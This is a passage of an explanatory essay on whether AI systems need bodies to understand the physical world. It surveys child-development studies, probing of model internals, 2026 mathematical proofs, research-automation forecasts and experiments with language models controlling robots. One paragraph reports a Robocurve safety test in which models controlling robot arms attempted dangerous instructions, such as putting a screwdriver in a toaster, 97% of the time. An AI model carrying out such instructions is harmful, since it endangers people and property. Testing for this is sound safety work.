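The opposite test comes from deaf children who can see and move but have no access to language, often because their hearing parents don't sign. Landau and Gleitman cite research showing that these children invent their own gesture systems, which develop on much the same schedule as ordinary language. So a child with a body and people to communicate with can make some progress toward language without being taught one.

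But people can have trouble reasoning about other people's beliefs when they lack words for mental states. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults in Nicaragua, where a new sign language emerged in schools from the late 1970s. The first group of signers had few signs for mental states such as knowing and believing. In a study published in 2009, Pyers and Senghas found that these adults often failed to predict what someone with a false belief would do, despite having lived among other people for decades. Younger signers with a richer version of the language could make these predictions. Two years later, the older group had picked up more of the signs for mental states and did better.

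These studies show that understanding the physical world doesn't depend on any one of sight, walking or arms, and that conversation can replace a surprising amount of what a missing sense would have supplied. They don't show that such understanding is possible without a body at all, because none of the people studied comes close to the situation of a language model. A blind person can touch and hear, a child with spinal muscular atrophy can see and reach, and all of them get hungry and have brains that evolution shaped for living in a body.

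### Looking inside a model

A text model loses every sense at once but reads vastly more than anyone ever has. Researchers often look for what it has learned by *probing*, or training a simple program to read a fact from the model's internal states. To find out whether the list of numbers that represents a city inside the model, *h*, contains, say, the city's latitude, researchers collect the lists for thousands of cities and look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make

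estimated latitude = w · h + b

as accurate as possible. They then try the formula on cities they had held back. If it works, the latitude was recoverable from the numbers. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the answers by itself. Success also doesn't prove that the model uses the information, so careful researchers change the numbers and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

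The experiment that made this approach famous used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", with no description of the board. It learned to suggest legal moves almost every time. A probe could identify from the model's internal states whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate below 2%, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the internal states to represent a flipped piece, the model suggested moves that were legal on the altered board.

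The Othello result was good evidence that predicting sequences can produce a model of whatever generates them. But Othello is an easy case because the moves completely determine the state of the board, whereas a written account of a kitchen leaves out nearly everything about it.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used simple probes of the Llama 2 models to recover the latitude and longitude of real places around the world, and the dates of historical figures and news headlines. For the largest model, the probe accounted for about 90% of the variation in location. It did much worse within New York City, presumably because people write more often about which country a town is in than about which side of a street a building is on.

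In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how close colour words were to one another inside text-only models with how similar the colours look to people. The two matched to a significant degree, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Blind adults judge red to be more like orange than like blue. Both they and the models have apparently learned how red relates to other colours from language, without ever seeing it.

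### Ratings of sights, smells and movements

Probes show that models contain some physical information, but not how much is missing. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* by asking models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that thousands of people had already used. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, were not directly about sensing or moving. Six concerned the senses, including taste, smell and signals from inside the body. Five concerned movement, such as how much people experience a "flower" through actions of the hand or torso. The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how *human beings* experience each word.

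Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. This table shows on how many scales they found no evidence that it did worse:

| Type of scale | GPT-3.5 (text only) | PaLM (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor (7 scales) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
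| Movement (5 scales) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Altogether, the models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons not directly related to the senses or movement, 4 of 24 related to the senses and 2 of 20 related to movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have done poorly on movement because people seldom describe their movements in words, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Only the first explanation implies that more detailed descriptions would help.

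Xu and colleagues tested whether learning from images helped by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. If it did, the newer model in each pair should have improved most on the scales most closely related to vision, such as how easy something is to picture, and that is what they found. How closely a scale relates to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% in Gemini's. GPT-4 also improved at rating touch, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough.

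The comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and OpenAI has not published the details. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4. Since DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, learning from images can't be the only way to reach that level of performance.

Other results also make the effect of images look less straightforward. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), most models scored between 50% and 70% on a test of sensory words, and BERT, an old text-only model, scored highest at 72%. Most of the models did worse on visual words than on words for the other senses, the opposite of what one would expect if images supplied the sensory knowledge missing from text.

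Training on people's ratings can fill some of this gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on human sensory and motor ratings. Beforehand, its ratings of how visual things are had a slightly negative correlation with people's, even though the model accepts images. The researchers also measured how closely the model matched people in which words it treated as similar. Training raised this correlation from 0.19 to 0.72.

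Part of the improvement may have come from Wu and colleagues teaching the model the test, since training it on questions and answers about the same subject barely improved its ratings. But training on Dutch ratings also raised the correlation for English words, to 0.58, and the model's ratings of movement improved even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. This looks more like learning how to report something the model had already picked up from text. Either way, it improved without moving anything, by using more inherited experience.

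Results also depend on how researchers question the models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list the properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in earlier experiments. People's lists draw heavily on bodily, emotional and social experience. No model's lists correlated with the human ones above 0.37, compared with a human ceiling above 0.9. The models came closer to people when they gave ratings instead. The paper also found features inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to sensing, moving and internal states. The models seem to contain more knowledge of such experience than they list unprompted.

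All these studies measure how closely models agree with people about words, rather than physical understanding. A model could know exactly what happens to a dropped egg and still give "egg" an odd score for torso movements, or match people's scores perfectly without knowing how to carry an egg. The models in Xu and colleagues' main comparison also date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

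### Do text and images lead to the same place?

If text and pictures both reflect the same world, models trained on either might end up organising it in the same way. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They took about 1,000 captioned pictures, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours inside each model. Their score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

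score = (number of shared neighbours) / 10

The better the language model, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. If this trend continued, what a text model learns would gradually approach what it would have learned by seeing.

However, the highest score was about 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but much remains unexplained, and Huh and colleagues left open how to interpret the score. A thousand pictures is also a coarse test. In a collection that small, a spaniel's nearest neighbours may just be the other animals, and two models could match on that while differing on everything that distinguishes one spaniel from another.

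*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, also challenges the rising trend. It showed that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly just because they are larger. When the researchers corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which things are close neighbours survived. So text and images seem to teach models some of the same groupings, but there is much less reason to think they lead to the same complete picture of the world.

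### Good directions from a bad map

A model can also perform very well with a mistaken picture of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), for which they trained models on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. Given a starting point and a destination, the models almost always produced valid routes. A probe could usually identify the junction the taxi had reached, so by the standards of the Othello experiment the models appeared to have learned the map.

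Then the researchers reconstructed the map that the models' directions implied. It included streets that don't exist, some of which ran at impossible angles or passed over other streets. Nearly 100% of the models' routes were still valid on ordinary journeys, but the share fell to about 67% when the researchers forced detours on just 1% of turns.

This is a serious warning about both probes and test scores, since both had looked excellent. It is weaker evidence that text can't teach a map, because models trained on random routes through the city coped with detours much better than models trained on efficient routes. Efficient routes don't show where wrong turns lead. Babies also wander when they crawl, which may be part of what makes crawling useful, but the taxi models benefited from wandering that was only described in text.

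### GPT-5.1 and the toy penguin

A more direct way to test whether a model understands space is to have it control a robot. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) connected GPT-5.1 to a small two-wheeled robot and told the model to find and touch a toy penguin. At each step, the model received one new still picture from the robot's camera, along with all the earlier pictures and its own notes. It then chose whether to go forward, reverse or turn, and by how much.

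The robot started facing a wall, and GPT-5.1 reached the penguin in four of five runs. In the other run, the robot got stuck against a table leg that it could neither see nor feel. In five more runs, GPT-5.1 had to knock the penguin over. It succeeded in two, found the penguin but didn't knock it over in one, and never found it in the other two.

Some of what GPT-5.1 did is hard to explain without a sense of how its movements changed the view. In one run, it drove forward until the penguin, which had been on the left of the picture, went out of view. It inferred that the penguin was now further to its left, turned that way and found it. In another run, it hit the penguin but was too close to see the result, so it backed away to check. The penguin was still standing, and GPT-5.1 hit it again.

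It was also clumsy. It tended to set off before it was facing the penguin and approached in a spiral. At one point it lost sight of the nearby penguin, noticed another in the distance and drove towards that one, although it had noted that the target was on the left.

Spinelli and Martins argue that this challenges the view that developing physical understanding requires a body, since GPT-5.1 had no training in a robot or a simulator. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that it had no such training, because the company hasn't published everything that went into the model. The test was also small, with only ten runs on one robot, and had no comparison. A simple program that turned until it detected a penguin and then drove straight at it might have done just as well at touching it, though it wouldn't have backed up to look.

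## How far has reasoning got without a body, and could it supply what is missing?

Language models steer small robots clumsily, but in 2026 they settled some of the hardest open questions in mathematics. If they can reason that well without a body, they might also be able to design the perception and physical skill they lack.

### Mathematics in 2026

The best-known result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked it out with the company's Claude model and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day.

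Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of joint work in which Alpöge chose the directions and Claude proposed and developed arguments. The blogger thezvi quotes Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the matching case, but near the end Claude "far outpaced" him. He doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof.

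People played a smaller part in the Navier–Stokes result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water and air flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit. In September, an internal OpenAI system proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the proof and a version of it in Lean. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. People still chose the problem, after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related one.

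Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the two problems, but even for a correct proof, its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards the prize.

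Four days later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers) takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. At that rate, doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the ordinary method. To show that no faster method exists, the proof had to rule out even methods nobody has thought of. Andreas Maier describes it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

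None of these tasks required a system to keep a body alive, watch anything or learn by moving. Navier–Stokes is the most interesting case because it concerns physical motion. The agents had never felt water or seen it swirl, but they got the physical understanding they needed from equations written down in the nineteenth century by people who had done both. Lean also supplies some of the correction that Pezzulo and colleagues expect from the physical world, since it rejects an invalid step however convincing it looks.

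The proofs are therefore strong evidence that a system can reason at the highest level without a body of its own. They don't show that the skill extends to everything else people do. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proofs also don't test whether a system can discover the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, which the ARC-AGI-3 games do test.

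### Longer tasks and better experiments

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a broader measure. Its *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR times people on a large set of tasks, records how often a model succeeds at each, and fits a curve. In simplified form, it is:

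chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon means that the model fails half its attempts at tasks that take a person 27 hours. If *b* were 1, the same model would succeed four times out of five only on tasks that take a person less than seven hours.

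Almost all of this work happens on a computer, and METR's original tasks were tidier than most jobs. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scored every answer, no other agents took part, and few tasks penalized mistakes. METR has since added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

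Neither of those tasks needs hands or eyes. Trial-and-error training works best when a computer can tell at once whether an answer is right, and nobody can score a philosophical argument that way. This is a simpler explanation for poor judgement than the missing body, though someone could still blame the body by pointing to Damasio's patients, who made bad choices after losing their bodily signals.

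Research also requires deciding what to try, which Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested separately from programming. They set eight AI research problems, in areas such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics chip. The main measure was:

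efficiency = chip hours the best expert needed / chip hours the model needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it typically needed less than half as much computation as the best expert, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. On this measure, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computation used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

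The models succeeded by tuning and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, so the test may have left little room for invention. The strongest experts were better at checking how much a score varied by chance. They began by measuring this, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to do so.

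All eight problems were easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the older Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never had to work without the rule.

### Can a system without a body form new hypotheses?

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a bodiless system will never get beyond recombining what it has read. On their view, new scientific hypotheses come from mental models built on physical sensation. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, replies to the strongest version of this view, that the reasoner must be in continuous physical contact with the world while forming the hypothesis. (*Abduction* is the kind of inference that introduces a new explanatory idea.)

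Farmer argues that a good representation can take the place of a body. Scientists draw diagrams so that the important structure is easy to see, and a system that can read a diagram can use that structure without having touched anything. The system doesn't need a body to use these drawing conventions, even though having bodies helped people create them.

His evidence is a single case from July 2026. Claude Fable 5 received a figure about gravitational memory, the lasting displacement that gravitational waves leave behind, and an instruction to search the web for similar-looking pictures. It noticed a resemblance to maps from weak lensing, in which astronomers infer where matter is from how it distorts images of distant galaxies. It then proposed that the two fields use the same mathematics. In both, apart from a constant, the central operation multiplies a pattern on a sphere by

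(ℓ − 1) × ℓ × (ℓ + 1) × (ℓ + 2)

where *ℓ* is a whole number that is larger for finer patterns. The product is zero when *ℓ* is 0 or 1, so both methods lose the same two coarsest kinds of pattern.

One genuine example is enough to refute a claim that something can never happen. Farmer acknowledges reasons to doubt this one: a person supplied the search strategy, the figure contained equations as well as drawings, and nobody had independently repeated the checks. He proposes a benchmark of 30 figures to settle the matter but reports no results from it.

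Even if the case stands, it covers only hypotheses that two known structures are really the same. Farmer doesn't expect his method to produce causal hypotheses, explanations of how something works, or designs for experiments. Those make up much of laboratory science, where he allows that the argument for a body may still hold in full. TasteVal offers some evidence about designing experiments, but only experiments that run on a computer.

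Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), it would check whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Much of what Einstein used was already on record, including the geometry of curved spaces and a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. A pass would show that a system can reach a revolutionary physical theory from inherited experience alone, but a failure would be harder to interpret because far less text existed in 1911 than today's models learn from.

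A system that passed would also have done only half of the science, because someone would still have to test its theory by observation. To check Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight, astronomers had to travel to photograph the 1919 eclipse.

### The bootstrapping argument

Many people in AI expect reasoning to make up for the missing stages by doing the research itself:

1. AI research happens mostly on computers, so it doesn't take a body.
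2. AI systems will soon do it as well as the best human researchers, and in far greater numbers.
3. Perception, world models (learned models of how surroundings change) and robot control are all products of AI research.
4. So a system without a body can build them afterwards.

This plan postpones the bodily layers and builds them in roughly the opposite order from evolution.

Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the clearest forecast for the second premise in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their first milestone is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers and no humans over the best human researchers and no AI. They all think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually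 all tasks before 2028. They describe this as automating all white-collar work, so a system could reach it without controlling a robot.

Their main evidence is a METR study inside Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true speed could be 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The estimate also relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement.

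The group's dates have moved a lot. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that in December 2025 the group had pushed autonomous coding back to the 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. It is reasonable to revise a forecast in response to evidence, but swings of several years suggest that the new dates are uncertain too. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

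### Where research is hard to check

The second premise is weakest where nobody can quickly tell good work from bad. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and warned that it may not have sped up as much in other work.

OpenAI's internal figures support that caution. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore probably below four hours, far below METR's 27 hours. But the two sets of tasks differ, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that real research is messier than the benchmarks and that the gap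 between forecasts and actual work is growing.

The agents are weak in areas that matter for bootstrapping. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 29% of those that involved building environments to train and test models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). To teach a robot in simulation, a system would need to be good at building environments. OpenAI's staff also credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, although one employee said an agent had suggested important ones.

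None of this disproves the second premise. Success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and these results provide no evidence that a body would have helped.

### Where research needs the physical world

The third premise runs into a different limit, because someone eventually has to try a robot controller on a robot. A standard formula for computer programs shows how much this could matter:

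overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p / s)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI accelerates and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share. Suppose half the time needed to develop a household robot goes into physical testing. Making the other half ten times faster would make the whole project only about 1.8 times faster, and even if that half took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast.

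Builders can shrink the physical share by using simulation, or get through it faster with more robots. A million one-minute attempts at picking up a cup would take one robot almost two years but a thousand robots only 17 hours. Running attempts in parallel doesn't work when each one depends on what was learned from the last. Jaffe and Sherburn note the same limit in computing, where a longer run allows more rounds of learning but a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. Some feedback is slow however many robots there are, such as whether a robot's joints will last for five years.

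Automated researchers could also ease the shortage of robot data by finding ways to learn from less of it, as Aw and colleagues did with video from a single child. Models have already begun to write their own tools for controlling robots. But a better learning method can't recover what nobody recorded, such as how hard a hand grips a wet glass, which someone would have to measure with sensors.

An AI system without a body could ask people to run its experiments, just as the children with spinal muscular atrophy relied on adults to fetch things. Its research would then move at the speed of human laboratories, but with better-chosen experiments.

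How much these delays matter depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI must pass the coffee test, bootstrapping still requires robots, so it only postpones the need for a body. If AGI covers only cognitive tasks, the missing abilities are mostly vision and spatial understanding, and an automated researcher could work on both using recorded video and simulations, without waiting for a robot.

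## What happens when a language model is given a robot to control?

In the bootstrapping argument, the body comes last. Researchers can already test a version of this by connecting a trained language model to a robot. If a mind must develop through movement to understand the physical world, the model should fail in ways that more time and better controls don't fix. If inherited experience is enough, the model should mostly need help controlling the motors.

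### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

The oldest method uses the model as a planner. In April 2022, researchers at Google presented SayCan, in which a language model broke a request into small steps. To clean up a spill, for example, a robot must get a rag and go to the spill. According to Understanding Robots, a publication about robotics, the model's general knowledge helped with such choices, since it could tell that a placemat makes a poor rag. The robot had a fixed list of skills, and SayCan gave each one a score:

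score = P(the skill helps with the request) × P(the skill succeeds from here)

The language model supplied the first probability. The second came from software that had learned from earlier attempts what the robot could do in a given situation. Other software carried out the movements, so the language model did not have to calculate how to move the arm.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces the movements itself. In 2023, Google researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, turned a camera image and an instruction into numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), ran on four chips outside the robot, and produced only one to three commands a second.

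Later VLAs are smaller and faster. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to compute one second of movement. VLAs also need many demonstrations. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) released more than 700 hours of two-armed robot demonstrations with its model MolmoAct 2, over 30 times as much robot data as the first MolmoAct used.

A language model can also write a program that reads the robot's sensors and sets its motors, as in the 2023 paper *Code as Policies*. Once the program is running, it can react without waiting for the model.

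In the remaining method, direct control, the model looks at a picture, sends a command, looks at the result and sends another. GPT-5.1 chased the toy penguin this way, but its robot had two wheels, which are much easier to control than an arm or legs.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) has already been trained on robot data, so its successes are weak evidence about training without a body. Having a language model control the robot directly is the purest test of what it learned from other sources, but this also penalises the model for being slow.

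### Anthropic's tests in July 2026

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, compared twelve language models from five providers, including Anthropic itself. It tested several ways of connecting the models to a robot arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and simple control problems. Most of the tests were in simulation.

The arm had to do kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Under direct control, a model sent seven numbers for each movement of the gripper, then received new pictures and force sensor readings. The models completed 0 to 5.5% of attempts, with Claude Mythos Preview the most successful. By comparison, MolmoAct scored 86%, according to Understanding Robots. Newer language models got further before failing, and often reached or touched the right object.

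The models struggled partly because they misjudged where things were. Berman and colleagues gave them a cursor they could move over the gripper camera's image to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. A compass reading also helped every model they tested with the four-legged robot. Neither tool gave the models any information about how to move, so some of what looked like poor motor skill was due to a lack of spatial information.

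The models were also too slow to keep legged robots balanced in real time, which would take about 83 commands a second. They produced only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so a toppling robot would usually hit the floor before the next command arrived. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while the models worked out each command. Even with unlimited time, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

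This is the clearest failure in the study, but it is less informative about the need for a body than it seems. The humanoid has 29 joints, and a person who had to stand up by specifying a numerical force for every joint would probably fall over too, despite a lifetime of standing up. Human reasoning doesn't control muscles in that much detail, so it is fairer to compare people with models that had an intermediate layer of control to work through.

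Writing programs was one such layer, and it worked better on the four-legged robot. Three Claude models wrote controllers that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, almost the whole trial. But the controllers were fragile. When the robot's starting positions included lying on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

The models could also train a controller by trial and error, choosing what to reward and how to design the network. With four hours for each attempt, the more advanced models trained controllers that were reasonably good at getting the four-legged robot to its feet, but none succeeded with the humanoid. This is a small working example of the bootstrapping argument, because a model without a body designed a system that then learned a physical skill, although it practiced in a simulator that people had built.

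Berman and colleagues also tested whether the models were only recalling well-known exercises from their training data. They invented a pinball-like game in which the player uses flippers to keep a ball in the air as long as possible. Newer Claude models were not much better than older ones on the first attempt, but improved more on later attempts, when they could revise their programs after seeing what had gone wrong.

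That learning was mostly short-lived. When the researchers deleted most of the earlier steps of an arm task from a model's context, only one model did significantly worse. With a map and some practice runs, models learned to send a robot down a simple L-shaped hallway without looking. Neither of the two strongest models finished a harder course after twenty practice runs.

In navigation, the models were worst at keeping track of the robot's own position. With a ready-made walking controller, they could cross a room to a marked table, but none could take a real robot once around the office corridors. Some acted as if they had turned a corner when they hadn't. Another, Grok 4.1 Fast, headed for the table's reflection in a glass door. One might expect this weakness in a system that has seen a great many pictures but has rarely had to relate what it sees to its own movement.

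### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Physical Intelligence (2025) remarked in December that language models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but couldn't write down the answers with a pencil. Nine months later, an OpenAI employee gave a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September 2026. By the fifth attempt, the model had painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge.

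Robocurve, a start-up that tests robot models, measured a similar jump. The success rate for putting a block in a bowl went from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. Understanding Robots reports that Astra could specify the exact positions the gripper should move to, whereas earlier language models had mostly needed a robotics model to carry out their instructions.

Phonandroid's *ChatGPT peut conduire une Toyota Corolla à votre place sans entraînement* describes how three engineers then had language models drive a real Toyota Corolla. They marked out a simple course with cones in an empty car park and kept a foot over the brake. Of the four models they tried, only Astra reached the end, on its second try. It took 5 minutes and 22 seconds to finish a course that would take a person less than a minute.

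Astra was also unusually good at building three-dimensional computer models of houses, car transmissions and similar objects. The same spatial ability could plausibly explain its success with robots, but this is unproven because Astra may also have learned from robot data. If the explanation is right, skill learned on a screen transferred to physical objects, which The Gradient's essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal* gave reasons to doubt.

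RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks designed by academics from several universities, gives a better idea of what transferred. Astra briefly had the highest average score, ahead of specialised robot models. According to a later article in Understanding Robots, Astra excelled at tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The reverse was true of the best specialised models. With a few more precision tasks, Astra might not have come first. RoboDojo now ranks systems like Astra separately from VLAs.

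The same contrast appears on real hardware. In September, Robocurve gave models control of a pair of robot arms and tested whether they would carry out dangerous instructions, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster. It also recorded how often the models succeeded at what they attempted. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Astra completed 60 of 97 attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and MolmoAct 2 completed 6 of 71. MolmoAct 2 had also completed none of its 100 trials on Robocurve's test with stationery.

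Yet when Ai2 hired the company Cortex AI to test MolmoAct 2, the model outperformed four other robotics models on seven of eight tasks. Both results could be right, because VLAs often work well on tasks close to their demonstrations and badly on others, and Cortex AI didn't compare MolmoAct 2 with Astra. On unfamiliar tasks, the general knowledge that a large language model learns from human records can evidently help more than hundreds of hours of robot data.

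Astra also improved without any further training. Robocurve used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to develop new controls that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The task was to stand three bottles upright. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, gives the results:

| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
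| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model, per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that even 70 trials with a 90% success rate give a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 96%. By the same method, the interval for ten successes in ten attempts extends down to 69%. The savings in time and money are less likely to be due to luck, and they imply that the earlier scores depended on both the model and the controls.

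### The humanoid that couldn't load the washing

In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine language models on a simulated version of the humanoid robot that every model in Anthropic's study had failed to control. This time, a separate controller kept the robot balanced. The models wrote and ran programs to direct it through ten household and industrial tasks. They had five practice runs at each task and could save instructions for themselves before being tested in scenes with different layouts and lighting.

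GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts. Its average score, which includes credit for unfinished tasks, was 71 out of 100, compared with 46 for the original GPT-6 Astra from September. Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and that GPT-6.2 Astra also did very well at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor.

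The models' main difficulty was using the robot's hands. No model put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once.

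Robots that learned from robot data show the same pattern of failures, so the lack of a body during training may not explain them, even though breaking a dish that one knows to be fragile looks like the gap between written facts and tacit skill. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, surveyed fourteen robot tasks for Epoch AI in February, before Astra existed. They found that robots that navigate were already in commercial use, while most tasks that involved handling objects remained in the laboratory.

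Their explanation is that navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Crossing a room also involves few of the contact forces that are hard to simulate. Precise hand movement is therefore hard for machines however they are trained, so a poor grasping score doesn't show that a model needed earlier experience in a body.

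Specialised robots handle some objects very reliably. Rivière and Denain describe one from Dyna Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. Warehouse robots that unload boxes succeed more than 99% of the time. But these jobs are simple and repetitive, and Rivière and Denain found that companies rarely demonstrated a skill on new objects in a new place. One exception was Physical Intelligence, whose model folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in an unfamiliar home.

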